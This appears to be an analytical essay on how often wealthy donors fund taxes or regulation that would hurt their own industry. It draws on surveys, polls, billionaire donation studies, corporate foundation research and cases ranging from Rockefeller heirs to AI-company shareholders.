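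Most technology entrepreneurs in a February 2017 survey supported higher taxes on high incomes. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports that 83% supported raising taxes on incomes over $1 million, and 76% on incomes over $250,000. The survey was sent to 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and 691 (16%) replied. The results cover the 603 who were US citizens or residents, most of whom were millionaires.

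The same entrepreneurs mostly opposed regulation. About 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 70% did not want the government to regulate Uber as strictly as taxis. The researchers also asked people to choose among four statements that combined a view on taxing the wealthy with a view on regulating business. Adding up the answers gives these totals:

| Group | Would tax the wealthy to fund social programs | Would tightly regulate business |
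|---|---|---|
| Technology entrepreneurs | 78% | 21% |
| Millionaires in the general public | 62% | 41% |
| Democratic donors | 97% | 64% |
| Republican donors | 24% | 4% |

Nearly four times as many entrepreneurs wanted to tax the wealthy as wanted tight regulation, so support for taxes on the rich is a poor guide to support for regulation, at least in this industry. This makes it hard to estimate how often people oppose their own industry, because most of the countable evidence is about taxes.

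The word "tightly" may have put some people off. The researchers also asked whether regulation of particular products, including drones, self-driving cars and internet data, should increase (scored 0), stay the same (0.5) or decrease (1). Their published figures imply that entrepreneurs averaged about 0.35 on the three technology products, which is possible only if at least 30% of the answers were "increase". So a substantial minority wanted more rules on specific technologies, though probably few of the respondents made drones or self-driving cars themselves.

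An experiment in the same survey tested whether entrepreneurs were protecting their own industry. Respondents rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that government regulation "of business" does more harm than good. For some of them, chosen at random, the statement named a particular industry instead. Entrepreneurs' average agreement was 2.6 for business in general, 2.9 for technology and 2.1 for finance. Self-interest may not explain the higher figure for technology, because Democratic donors also thought worse of regulation when the statement named technology, and their answers shifted by more than the entrepreneurs' did.

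Entrepreneurs may therefore oppose regulation mainly because of what they believe about markets. In a separate survey at Stanford, computer science students were less favorable to regulation than biology students, even though few in either group could have had a company to protect. If people with these beliefs are more likely to enter the industry, many of them would oppose regulating it even after selling all their shares. Attitudes may have changed since 2017, because the survey came before most of the public criticism of Facebook and well before ChatGPT.

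### Polls of millionaires and who paid for them

More recent polls have found that most millionaires support higher taxes on the rich. Patriotic Millionaires, which campaigns for those taxes, commissioned the best-known ones.

The polling company Survation questioned more than 2,300 millionaires in G20 countries for a report published in January 2024. Two-thirds said they would support higher taxes on themselves if the money improved public services and infrastructure, according to Mother Jones' *Global Millionaires Say Yes to Taxing Extreme Wealth, Poll Finds* (2024). This is the most useful of the questions because it was about the respondents' own taxes. But it was also conditional on better services, which a real tax does not guarantee.

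In June 2024 the group published a YouGov poll of Americans with more than $1 million in assets, not counting their homes. Fortune (2024) reported that 59% supported making the world's billionaires pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year. About as many wanted a higher tax rate on income above $100 million. The respondents supported tax increases "for people richer than them" (Money, 2024), and hardly any of them would have owed either tax.

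Survation polled 3,900 millionaires in G20 countries between December 2025 and January 2026. Nearly two-thirds supported a 2% wealth tax on multimillionaires and billionaires, and less than a fifth opposed it, according to Pinner (2026) in *Two-Thirds Of Millionaires Back 2% Wealth Tax, G20 Poll Says*. Some respondents might have owed this tax, depending on the threshold for a multimillionaire.

A group that pays for a poll can choose favorable questions and publicize the best answers without altering any results. Polling millionaires online also has weaknesses. Survation's *Survey of G20 Millionaires* (2026) explains that the company invited members of an online panel and did not adjust the results to match the real population of millionaires. Online polls of rare groups also attract people who don't belong to those groups. If 5% of a panel had $1 million apart from their homes, and 2% of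 the rest claimed to, by mistake or to qualify for the survey, more than a quarter of the "millionaires" would not be millionaires.

Who paid does not fully explain the results, though. Broockman and colleagues had no connection with the campaign, and 62% of the millionaires in their sample of the general public chose a statement that included taxing the wealthy. That sample had only about 70 millionaires, and they too had described themselves as millionaires online.

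The Chicago survey's 17% is still far lower. Its respondents were richer than most people in the online polls, and they answered a question about "heavy" taxes. A dentist with $1.2 million in savings can support a tax on billionaires without having to pay it, while someone with $50 million has more reason to worry that it will be extended to them. Support probably falls as respondents become more likely to pay the tax themselves, but the surveys differ in too many ways to show by how much.

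### What the 100 richest Americans said and funded

Surveys almost never reach billionaires. In the interview *A Welcome New Twist on America's Tax Future*, the political scientist Benjamin Page explained that researchers can't expect someone like Bill Gates to give them half an hour. For the book *Billionaires and Stealth Politics*, Page, Jason Seawright and Matthew Lacombe instead searched the web for public statements and recorded actions by the 100 richest Americans over ten years. They took the names from a Forbes list, so their results included billionaires with no public statements or recorded actions.

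Jacobin's *The Ultra-Rich Are Ultra-Conservative* (2019) reports that 96% of the billionaires said nothing in public about Social Security, the US state pension, over the ten years. Yet some 36% hosted political fund-raisers or collected contributions from other people.

The difference between what billionaires said and what they funded was clearest on the estate tax. According to Salon (2015), those who spoke about the tax often favored it. But 12 of the 100 billionaires gave to organizations that focused on the tax, and all 12 supported groups that wanted to reduce it. If each donor had been equally likely to choose either side, all 12 would have chosen the same side only about once in 2,000 times.

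This does not prove hypocrisy, because the speakers and the donors may have been different people. Billionaires who like the estate tax can say so in interviews, while those who dislike it may prefer to pay a lobbying group and avoid the publicity. The study could also miss gifts to groups that don't name their donors. But unless supporters of the tax were much better at hiding their gifts, the money went overwhelmingly against it.

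In a Guardian article quoted by Common Dreams (2018), the researchers made the broader claim that most US billionaires had given large sums to advance "unpopular, inequality-exacerbating, highly conservative economic policies". This claim is harder to interpret than the estate-tax figures, because a gift to a party or a broad political network supports many policies at once. A billionaire may give to Republicans because of abortion or foreign policy and not care much about taxes.

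No donors in favor of the estate tax were found among 100 billionaires, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. That rate is for a tax that falls on rich people from every industry. The rate for rules on a billionaire's own industry could well be lower, since technology entrepreneurs were much more willing to accept taxes than regulation.

### Shares of rich people who signed, joined or paid

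The economists who advised Senator Elizabeth Warren estimated that her 2019 wealth tax would apply to about 75,000 households. Nineteen people signed the letter in favor of such a tax.

The comparison for Patriotic Millionaires is less precise. Members must have at least $5 million in assets or an annual income of at least $1 million. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances suggests that around 4 million US households meet the asset requirement. Roughly 800,000 tax returns a year show incomes that meet the other requirement, and the group has one member for every 4,000 of those returns.

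| Group | Approximate size | Action | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households facing Warren's tax | 75,000 | Signed the 2019 letter | 19 | 0.03% |
| US households with $5 million or more | 4 million | Joined Patriotic Millionaires | 200 | 0.005% |
| California billionaires | 200 | Funded Proposition 40 | None known | 0% |
| California billionaires | 200 | Actively opposed it | 22 | 11% |
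| Rockefeller heirs | 70 | Gave their own money against oil | 3 | 4% |
| Facebook's early millionaires | 1,000 | Funded action against Facebook | 1 | 0.1% |

Only the last two rows concern the industry that made people rich. The Rockefeller figure is relatively high, perhaps because the heirs had little oil money left to lose and two family charities were already involved. Finding three cases among 70 heirs is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 12%. The heirs are related and talk to each other, so they provide less evidence than 70 unrelated people would.

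The first two shares are low partly because most of these people were never asked. One couple recruited the other signers of the 2019 letter, and many rich Americans have probably never heard of Patriotic Millionaires. The shares therefore measure how many rich people had helped by the time of the count, not how many would help if asked.

Even so, far fewer wealthy people put money behind these policies than say they support them. If 59% of households with $5 million supported a tax on billionaires, as in the YouGov poll, that would be about 2.4 million households. Patriotic Millionaires has one dues-paying member for every 12,000 of them. Few wealthy people sign public letters either, although signing costs less than paying dues. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 400 millionaires and billionaires from 24 countries signed the January 2026 letter to leaders at Davos. Roughly 20 million people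 worldwide have $1 million excluding their homes, so about one in 50,000 signed.

Most people never give money to most of the causes they support, so such figures don't necessarily show that rich supporters of taxes are insincere. A fairer comparison is with equally rich people on the other side. Among California's billionaires, 22 opposed Proposition 40, according to Common Dreams, and none is known to have funded it. Among the 100 richest Americans, 12 gave money to oppose the estate tax and none gave money to support it. In both cases, roughly one billionaire in nine acted against the tax, and the great majority on either side took no recorded action.

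### How the answer depends on the group

Marc Benioff funded the campaign for San Francisco's tax on large companies while he was running one. About 400 businesses faced the tax, so he was one business leader in 400, or 0.25%. But most of those businesses spent nothing on either side. Among the six best-known corporate and individual donors, Benioff and the five opponents listed earlier, he was one in six, or 17%. The 0.25% figure is the better guide to whether a business leader will fund a campaign to tax their own company, because the 17% figure helps only if we already know that the person will spend money on the measure.

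The same difficulty arises with the Sandlers, who ran one of the largest US mortgage lenders. If nobody else at the 20 largest lenders did anything similar, the observed rate is 5%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. Adding the heads of hundreds of small lenders would make the rate look tiny, but it would also make the group less useful for predicting what the head of a very large company will do.

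For AI companies, the rate depends even more on which group is counted. One of Anthropic's seven co-founders, Dario Amodei, has made a large personal gift to a super PAC that favors regulation. That is 14% of the co-founders, compared with less than 0.2% of the staff. It is reasonable to consider the co-founders separately because they have more at stake, more money to give and more influence over the company. But one case in seven provides almost no information about the true rate, since it is consistent with anything from 0.4% to 58%.

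A narrower comparison group resembles the person in question more closely but contains fewer people to count. The most relevant group here is people who still own most of their shares and are considering a rule that would clearly hurt them. No published figures give a reliable rate for this group, and the known cases are too few and too different from one another to provide one.

### Counting people or counting dollars

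Counting people helps predict whether another wealthy person will give, but counting dollars is more useful for predicting which side will have the larger campaign. The two methods can give very different results for the same dispute.

Google founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page both paid to defeat Proposition 40. Each faced a tax bill of about $13 billion, which implies a fortune of about $260 billion. Together they were 1% of California's billionaires but held about a quarter of the group's wealth, which Boll and colleagues estimated at roughly $2 trillion. Weighted by wealth, opposition among the billionaires was therefore at least twice the 11% in the table.

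Willingness to pay the tax also looks more common when counted in dollars. Mark Zuckerberg, who made arrangements to pay, was one of about 200 billionaires, or 0.5% of them, but his expected bill of $10 billion implies a fortune of about $200 billion, or nearly 10% of the group's total wealth. Because one person's decision can change a dollar-based rate by that much, the rate is a very unstable guide to what the next billionaire will do.

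Money given to campaigns is even more concentrated than wealth. By Fortune's count, fewer than 6% of the state's billionaires supplied the first $118 million for the main committee against the tax. In the fight over AI regulation, three gifts far outweighed those of dozens of employees on the other side.

Dollar totals also depend on which committees are included. In August 2026 the California Secretary of State (2026) listed $31.4 million in contributions for Proposition 40 and $11.3 million against it, but counted only committees formed for that measure. The billionaires had given most of their money to Building a Better California, which was also promoting other measures. Fortune (2026) included the wider effort to block the tax and found more than $187 million against it, nearly six times what the supporters had raised.

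## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Without a reliable estimate of how often people who still own most of their shares fund regulation of their industry, the next best guide is to compare the circumstances of the donors who did. In the table below, the age of the business is the time from its founding to the donor's first major gift.

| Donor | Exposure when giving | Who decided | Age of the business | Whom the rule would hit | Known giving | Result |
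|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller charities | About 6% of assets | Heirs and staff | 145 years | Oil companies | $400,000 for reporting, over $3 million later | Lawsuits, but no rule clearly upheld |
| Patriotic Millionaires | Their own taxes | Entrepreneurs, investors, heirs | Varied | Rich people in every industry | $4.8 million in 2023 | Mostly defeats |
| William Gates Sr. | His own taxes | Himself | Varied | High earners | $500,000 | Voters rejected it |
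| Marc Benioff | Large | Founder | 19 years | His own company and others | Almost $8 million, with Salesforce | Passed |
| The Sandlers | About $2 billion until 2006 | The couple who ran the company | 39 years | Mainly competitors | $6 million before the sale, over $33 million in all | Guidance in 2006, law in 2010 |
| Derek Webb | Small | Inventor | 19 years | Betting shops | £500,000 in the first years | £2 limit |
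| Chris Hughes | None known | Founder | 15 years | Facebook | Unknown part of $10 million | No breakup |
| Pierre Omidyar | Large in eBay, none known in Facebook | Founder and staff | 24 years | Facebook and Google | About $2 million | No breakup |
| Ford Foundation | Some Ford Motor shares | Staff | 67 years | Carmakers, among many others | $410,000 to start one group | Limits on lead in gasoline |
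| Pew | Probably none by 1998 | Staff and heirs | About 110 years | Energy companies | $12 million in 1998 | No climate law |
| Patrick Reynolds | None | Heir | 111 years | Cigarette makers | Mainly his time | No advertising ban |
| Dario Amodei | About $14 billion | Founder | 5 years | AI companies, lightly | $1 million | Main candidate lost |
| Other AI-company employees | Often most of their wealth | Employees | 5 years at Anthropic | AI companies, lightly | About $4.8 million | Main candidate lost |
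| Jaan Tallinn | Unknown, possibly very large | Early investor | Gave before Anthropic existed | AI companies, severely | No full total | No halt |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $500 million of Anthropic shares, in a non-profit since 2025 | Donors and staff | Gave before Anthropic existed | No single target | $55 million to one research center | Hard to isolate |

The size of the gifts does not explain the results. Webb and Benioff each asked for one specific measure and got it. Patriotic Millionaires supports a long list of bills and has won little. But Gates also backed a specific measure, and it lost by almost two to one.

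### Testing seven conditions

A single donor who gave without meeting a condition shows that the condition is not necessary. But everyone in the table gave, so showing that a condition makes people more likely to give would require a comparison with similar people who did not. Peter Thiel is one of the few such people available for comparison. He sold nearly all his Facebook shares, as Hughes did, and stayed on the company's board.

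| Condition | A case that fits | A case that does not | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low exposure | Hughes had sold his shares | Benioff still ran Salesforce | Helps |
| Inherited money | Patrick Reynolds | Webb invented his games | Hard to separate from low exposure |
| Distance in time | Pew, after a century | Anthropic's staff, after five years | Hard to separate from low exposure |
| Professional staff | Ford Foundation | The Sandlers chose for themselves | Helps if the staff are independent of the company |
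| Scandal or scientific consensus | Rockefeller charities and climate change | The Sandlers, six years before the 2008 crisis | Helps |
| A group to join | Members of Patriotic Millionaires | Webb started his own campaign | Helps |
| A rule that spares the donor | The Sandlers | Tallinn | Close to necessary when exposure is high |

None of the seven is necessary by itself. But nearly all the donors who took on a particular industry or company stood to lose little if they won. Hughes would have lost nothing. A climate law that cut the value of oil shares by 10% would have cost the Rockefeller Family Fund 0.6% of its endowment. Benioff had a lot of money in Salesforce, but the San Francisco tax came to at most 0.1% of the company's annual revenue of about $10 billion.

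Having little to lose financially if a rule passes comes closest to being a necessary condition for funding it. Donors may have little to lose because they own few shares or because they chose a rule that would barely affect the shares they own. Tallinn is the only likely exception. With so few cases, the pattern could partly be chance, and many proposed rules would cost shareholders little anyway.

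Rich supporters of wealth taxes have asked to lose more money, but signing a letter cost them nothing, and the tax would not have restricted how their businesses operate.

### Old money, inherited money and sold shares

The Rockefeller and Pew fortunes were old, the donors had inherited the money or worked for a foundation, and little of it was still in oil. We cannot tell from those cases which of these facts mattered. Hughes and Webb had made their own money fairly recently but also had little of it left in the industry it came from, so having little at stake can be enough for a donor to fund regulation, even without an old or inherited fortune.

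A better test would be to look at heirs whose old fortune is still in the family company. The Mars family still owns its candy company, and Mars heirs backed the campaign to repeal the estate tax. This is only suggestive, because they would have owed the tax whatever assets they held, but it does show that heirs to an old fortune can still pay for a campaign against a tax.

Research on billionaires' public statements also casts doubt on whether inheritance is enough. In *Not All Billionaires Detest Taxation*, Glasius and van Haperen collected three decades of remarks about personal taxes by the 100 richest billionaires in democracies. They divided the billionaires into the self-made, heirs and "wealth-increasers", who had enlarged an inherited fortune. The wealth-increasers opposed taxes most fiercely. Inheriting money may make people more willing to pay taxes only if they stop building the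 business.

Older billionaires were more favorable to taxes than younger ones, and those in finance and technology were more favorable than those in other industries. These findings are preliminary and cover only what people said. The donor's age is also different from the fortune's age. Most of Anthropic's new millionaires are young, and their fortunes are new.

### When a foundation serves the company

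The Ford Foundation's staff could pay for lawsuits over car pollution because Ford Motor did not control them. Company-run foundations also employ professionals, but they behave quite differently. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues studied 324 foundations of large American companies between 1998 and 2014.

The researchers began with the issues each company lobbied on and the congressional committees that handled them. Members of Congress move between committees, so a representative can suddenly become more important to a company. They then checked whether the company's foundation gave more to charities in that representative's district. They compared the same foundation and district over time, so a factory the company had always had there could not explain the result.

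When a representative left Congress, company foundations' donations to the district fell and later recovered. A charity with a member of Congress on its board was also more than four times as likely to receive a grant from a company foundation, after accounting for the charity's state, size and field. In 2010, for example, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Representative Joe Baca, who sat on the House Financial Services Committee while Walmart was fighting credit-card companies over their fees.

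To estimate how much of the charity was political, the researchers compared it with donations from the companies' political action committees, which give to candidates. They assumed that all of the committees' donations were political. When a company's issues overlapped 10% more with a representative's committee work, its political donations rose by about 6.4% and its charity by 0.4%. The ratio gives the estimate:

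*political share of charity = 0.040 ÷ 0.637 = 6.3%*

American companies gave about $18 billion to charity in 2014, so 6.3% of that would be $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what their political committees gave to candidates. The estimate assumes that a legislator's committee seat makes both kinds of gift more useful to the company in the same proportion. If the seat increased the usefulness of political donations by twice as much as that of charitable gifts, the share would be 12.6%, which would still leave most company charity needing another explanation.

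A second study, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), examined public comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016 by companies and the non-profits their foundations funded. In the year after a company's foundation gave to a non-profit, the non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other groups' comments did. When a recent grantee had commented, regulators' discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's own comment.

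The companies may have bought these opinions, or they may have funded groups that already agreed with them. The Coca-Cola Foundation's $1 million gift to an association of children's dentists looks more like a purchase. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to describe the evidence as "unclear".

Seats on a charity's board may matter even more than grants. Ahn, Houston and Kim (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found that charities lobby for the interests of companies whose directors sit on their boards. Such charities spent 12–14% more on lobbying about the companies' issues, according to INFORMS's *New Study Reveals Corporate Directors on Charity Boards Drive Pro-Corporate Lobbying* (2025). The lobbying also shifted when directors joined or left. One exception is the Pew trusts, which went on to pay for climate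 campaigns even though a Sun Oil director chaired their grants committee for many years.

Independence from the company therefore seems to matter more than having professional staff. But independence only makes such grants possible; the tobacco families' foundations had independent staff and still left cigarette laws alone. It is too early to say how independent the charities with AI money will be. *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Amodei may vote the shares other people give to two charity funds, though this does not let him choose the grants.

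### How heirs come to act

The best evidence on how rich people turn against their own advantages comes from Rachel Sherman, a sociologist at The New School. She has interviewed more than 80 people she calls "class traitors", who use their money or connections to challenge the system that benefits them. They are aged 19 to 81 and are mostly heirs, according to her interview with Altomonte.

Sherman explained in Nonprofit Quarterly that many heirs first have to find out what they own. Their families rarely discuss money, fathers or male advisers usually control it, and understanding the family's trusts can take years. When an heir then wants to give much of the money away, financial advisers warn of the risk, and they also earn less when a client's fortune shrinks. Parents may feel their child is calling them bad people for having saved.

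Sherman attributes this resistance to what rich people, like most Americans, learn about money, rather than to simple greed. She thinks they come to see earning and saving as signs of good character, and so keep accumulating long after they have enough. Friends with less money can change that view, for instance when an heir notices that a family vacation costs as much as a friend's rent for a year. Other rich people can help with practical matters, such as planning the gifts and persuading relatives.

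Sherman went through this herself. In her twenties she gave away 10% of an inheritance, then let the rest grow for years. After she began the interviews, she gave away more than $700,000 in three years, over half her investments. She credits the people who organize wealthy donors.

Her interviews cannot show how often such groups change someone's mind, because she looked for people who were already acting, and the groups may mainly attract heirs who would have given anyway. The best-known group is Resource Generation, for rich people under 35. Its membership has grown tenfold, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. *Moving Money and Shifting Power for Social Justice*, a later Women's Philanthropy Institute study of 28 current and former members, has the same limitation. It lists six practices the members share, including giving up power and being open about money. None of the six is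 specifically about regulating the industry that made the family rich.

Sherman found people who speak out about their family's company, such as descendants of the founders of Procter & Gamble. But her younger subjects, who were the most likely to consider giving everything away, tended to prefer local movements to working through government. Older ones were more interested in a stronger welfare state.

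Many donors from AI companies already had such a community in effective altruism. The Sandlers and Webb did without one, but they had enough money to hire people and start their own organizations. A group probably helps most when a donor is unsure what to do or afraid of acting alone.

### Evidence of harm and inside knowledge

Evidence of harm is not enough on its own to make donors act against the industry that made them rich. Climate science gave the Rockefeller charities a strong case against Exxon, and Hughes published his article a year after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The tobacco foundations had evidence at least as strong but did not act on it.

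Some donors acted before any scandal or consensus because they knew the business. Herbert Sandler distrusted mortgage brokers years before the crisis, and Webb knew from his own game how fast the betting terminals were. AI researchers disagree about how dangerous the technology is, but those who expect the worst can likewise give without waiting for the others to agree. Inside knowledge may therefore take the place of public agreement, although people who have it usually also have shares, colleagues and a salary in the industry.

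### Did anyone fund a strict rule on a company they still owned?

There is no clear example of a donor who funded support for a strict rule while most of their wealth was in a company the rule would apply to. Each of the closest cases does not meet at least one of these conditions.

Among the finished campaigns, Benioff's comes closest to a donor funding regulation of the industry that made him rich. He funded a campaign to tax the company he ran, and the tax became law. But the tax cost Salesforce little and did not change what the company could sell or how it made its products. The Sandlers had about $2 billion at risk and funded a push for stricter rules, but most of those rules would have changed little at their own bank.

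Anthropic's shareholders have money at stake in the industry. In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, Cameron (2026) calculates from the company's filings that employees' shares and options were worth close to $250 billion at the offer price. Cameron also cites an outside estimate that puts up to 2,800 employees above $10 million and 600 early employees above $100 million.

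Their gifts have mainly supported light rules. Public First raised about $3.4 million in the quarter when Amodei gave his $1 million, and passed $3.3 million of that to a committee that backed Alex Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The disclosure law Bores was best known for costs Anthropic very little. The gift was still a big change for Amodei. His earlier donations included $5,000 to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign effort, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*.

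Some employees may have given up a larger share of their holdings. The size of Peter Lofgren's holding is not public, but if it were $100 million, his gifts of about $1 million would be 1% of it, compared with less than 0.01% of Amodei's. Lofgren's money also went to supporters of fairly light rules.

Tallinn is the strongest example, since he supports groups whose proposals would halt the work of Anthropic, a company he invested in. But he was already rich from Skype and would still be wealthy if he lost his entire stake. He had also taken up the cause before he bought the shares, so he did not turn against a business that had made him rich. The size of his stake is undisclosed, but if it is only a small part of his wealth, even the strongest example is a donor with little of his fortune at risk.
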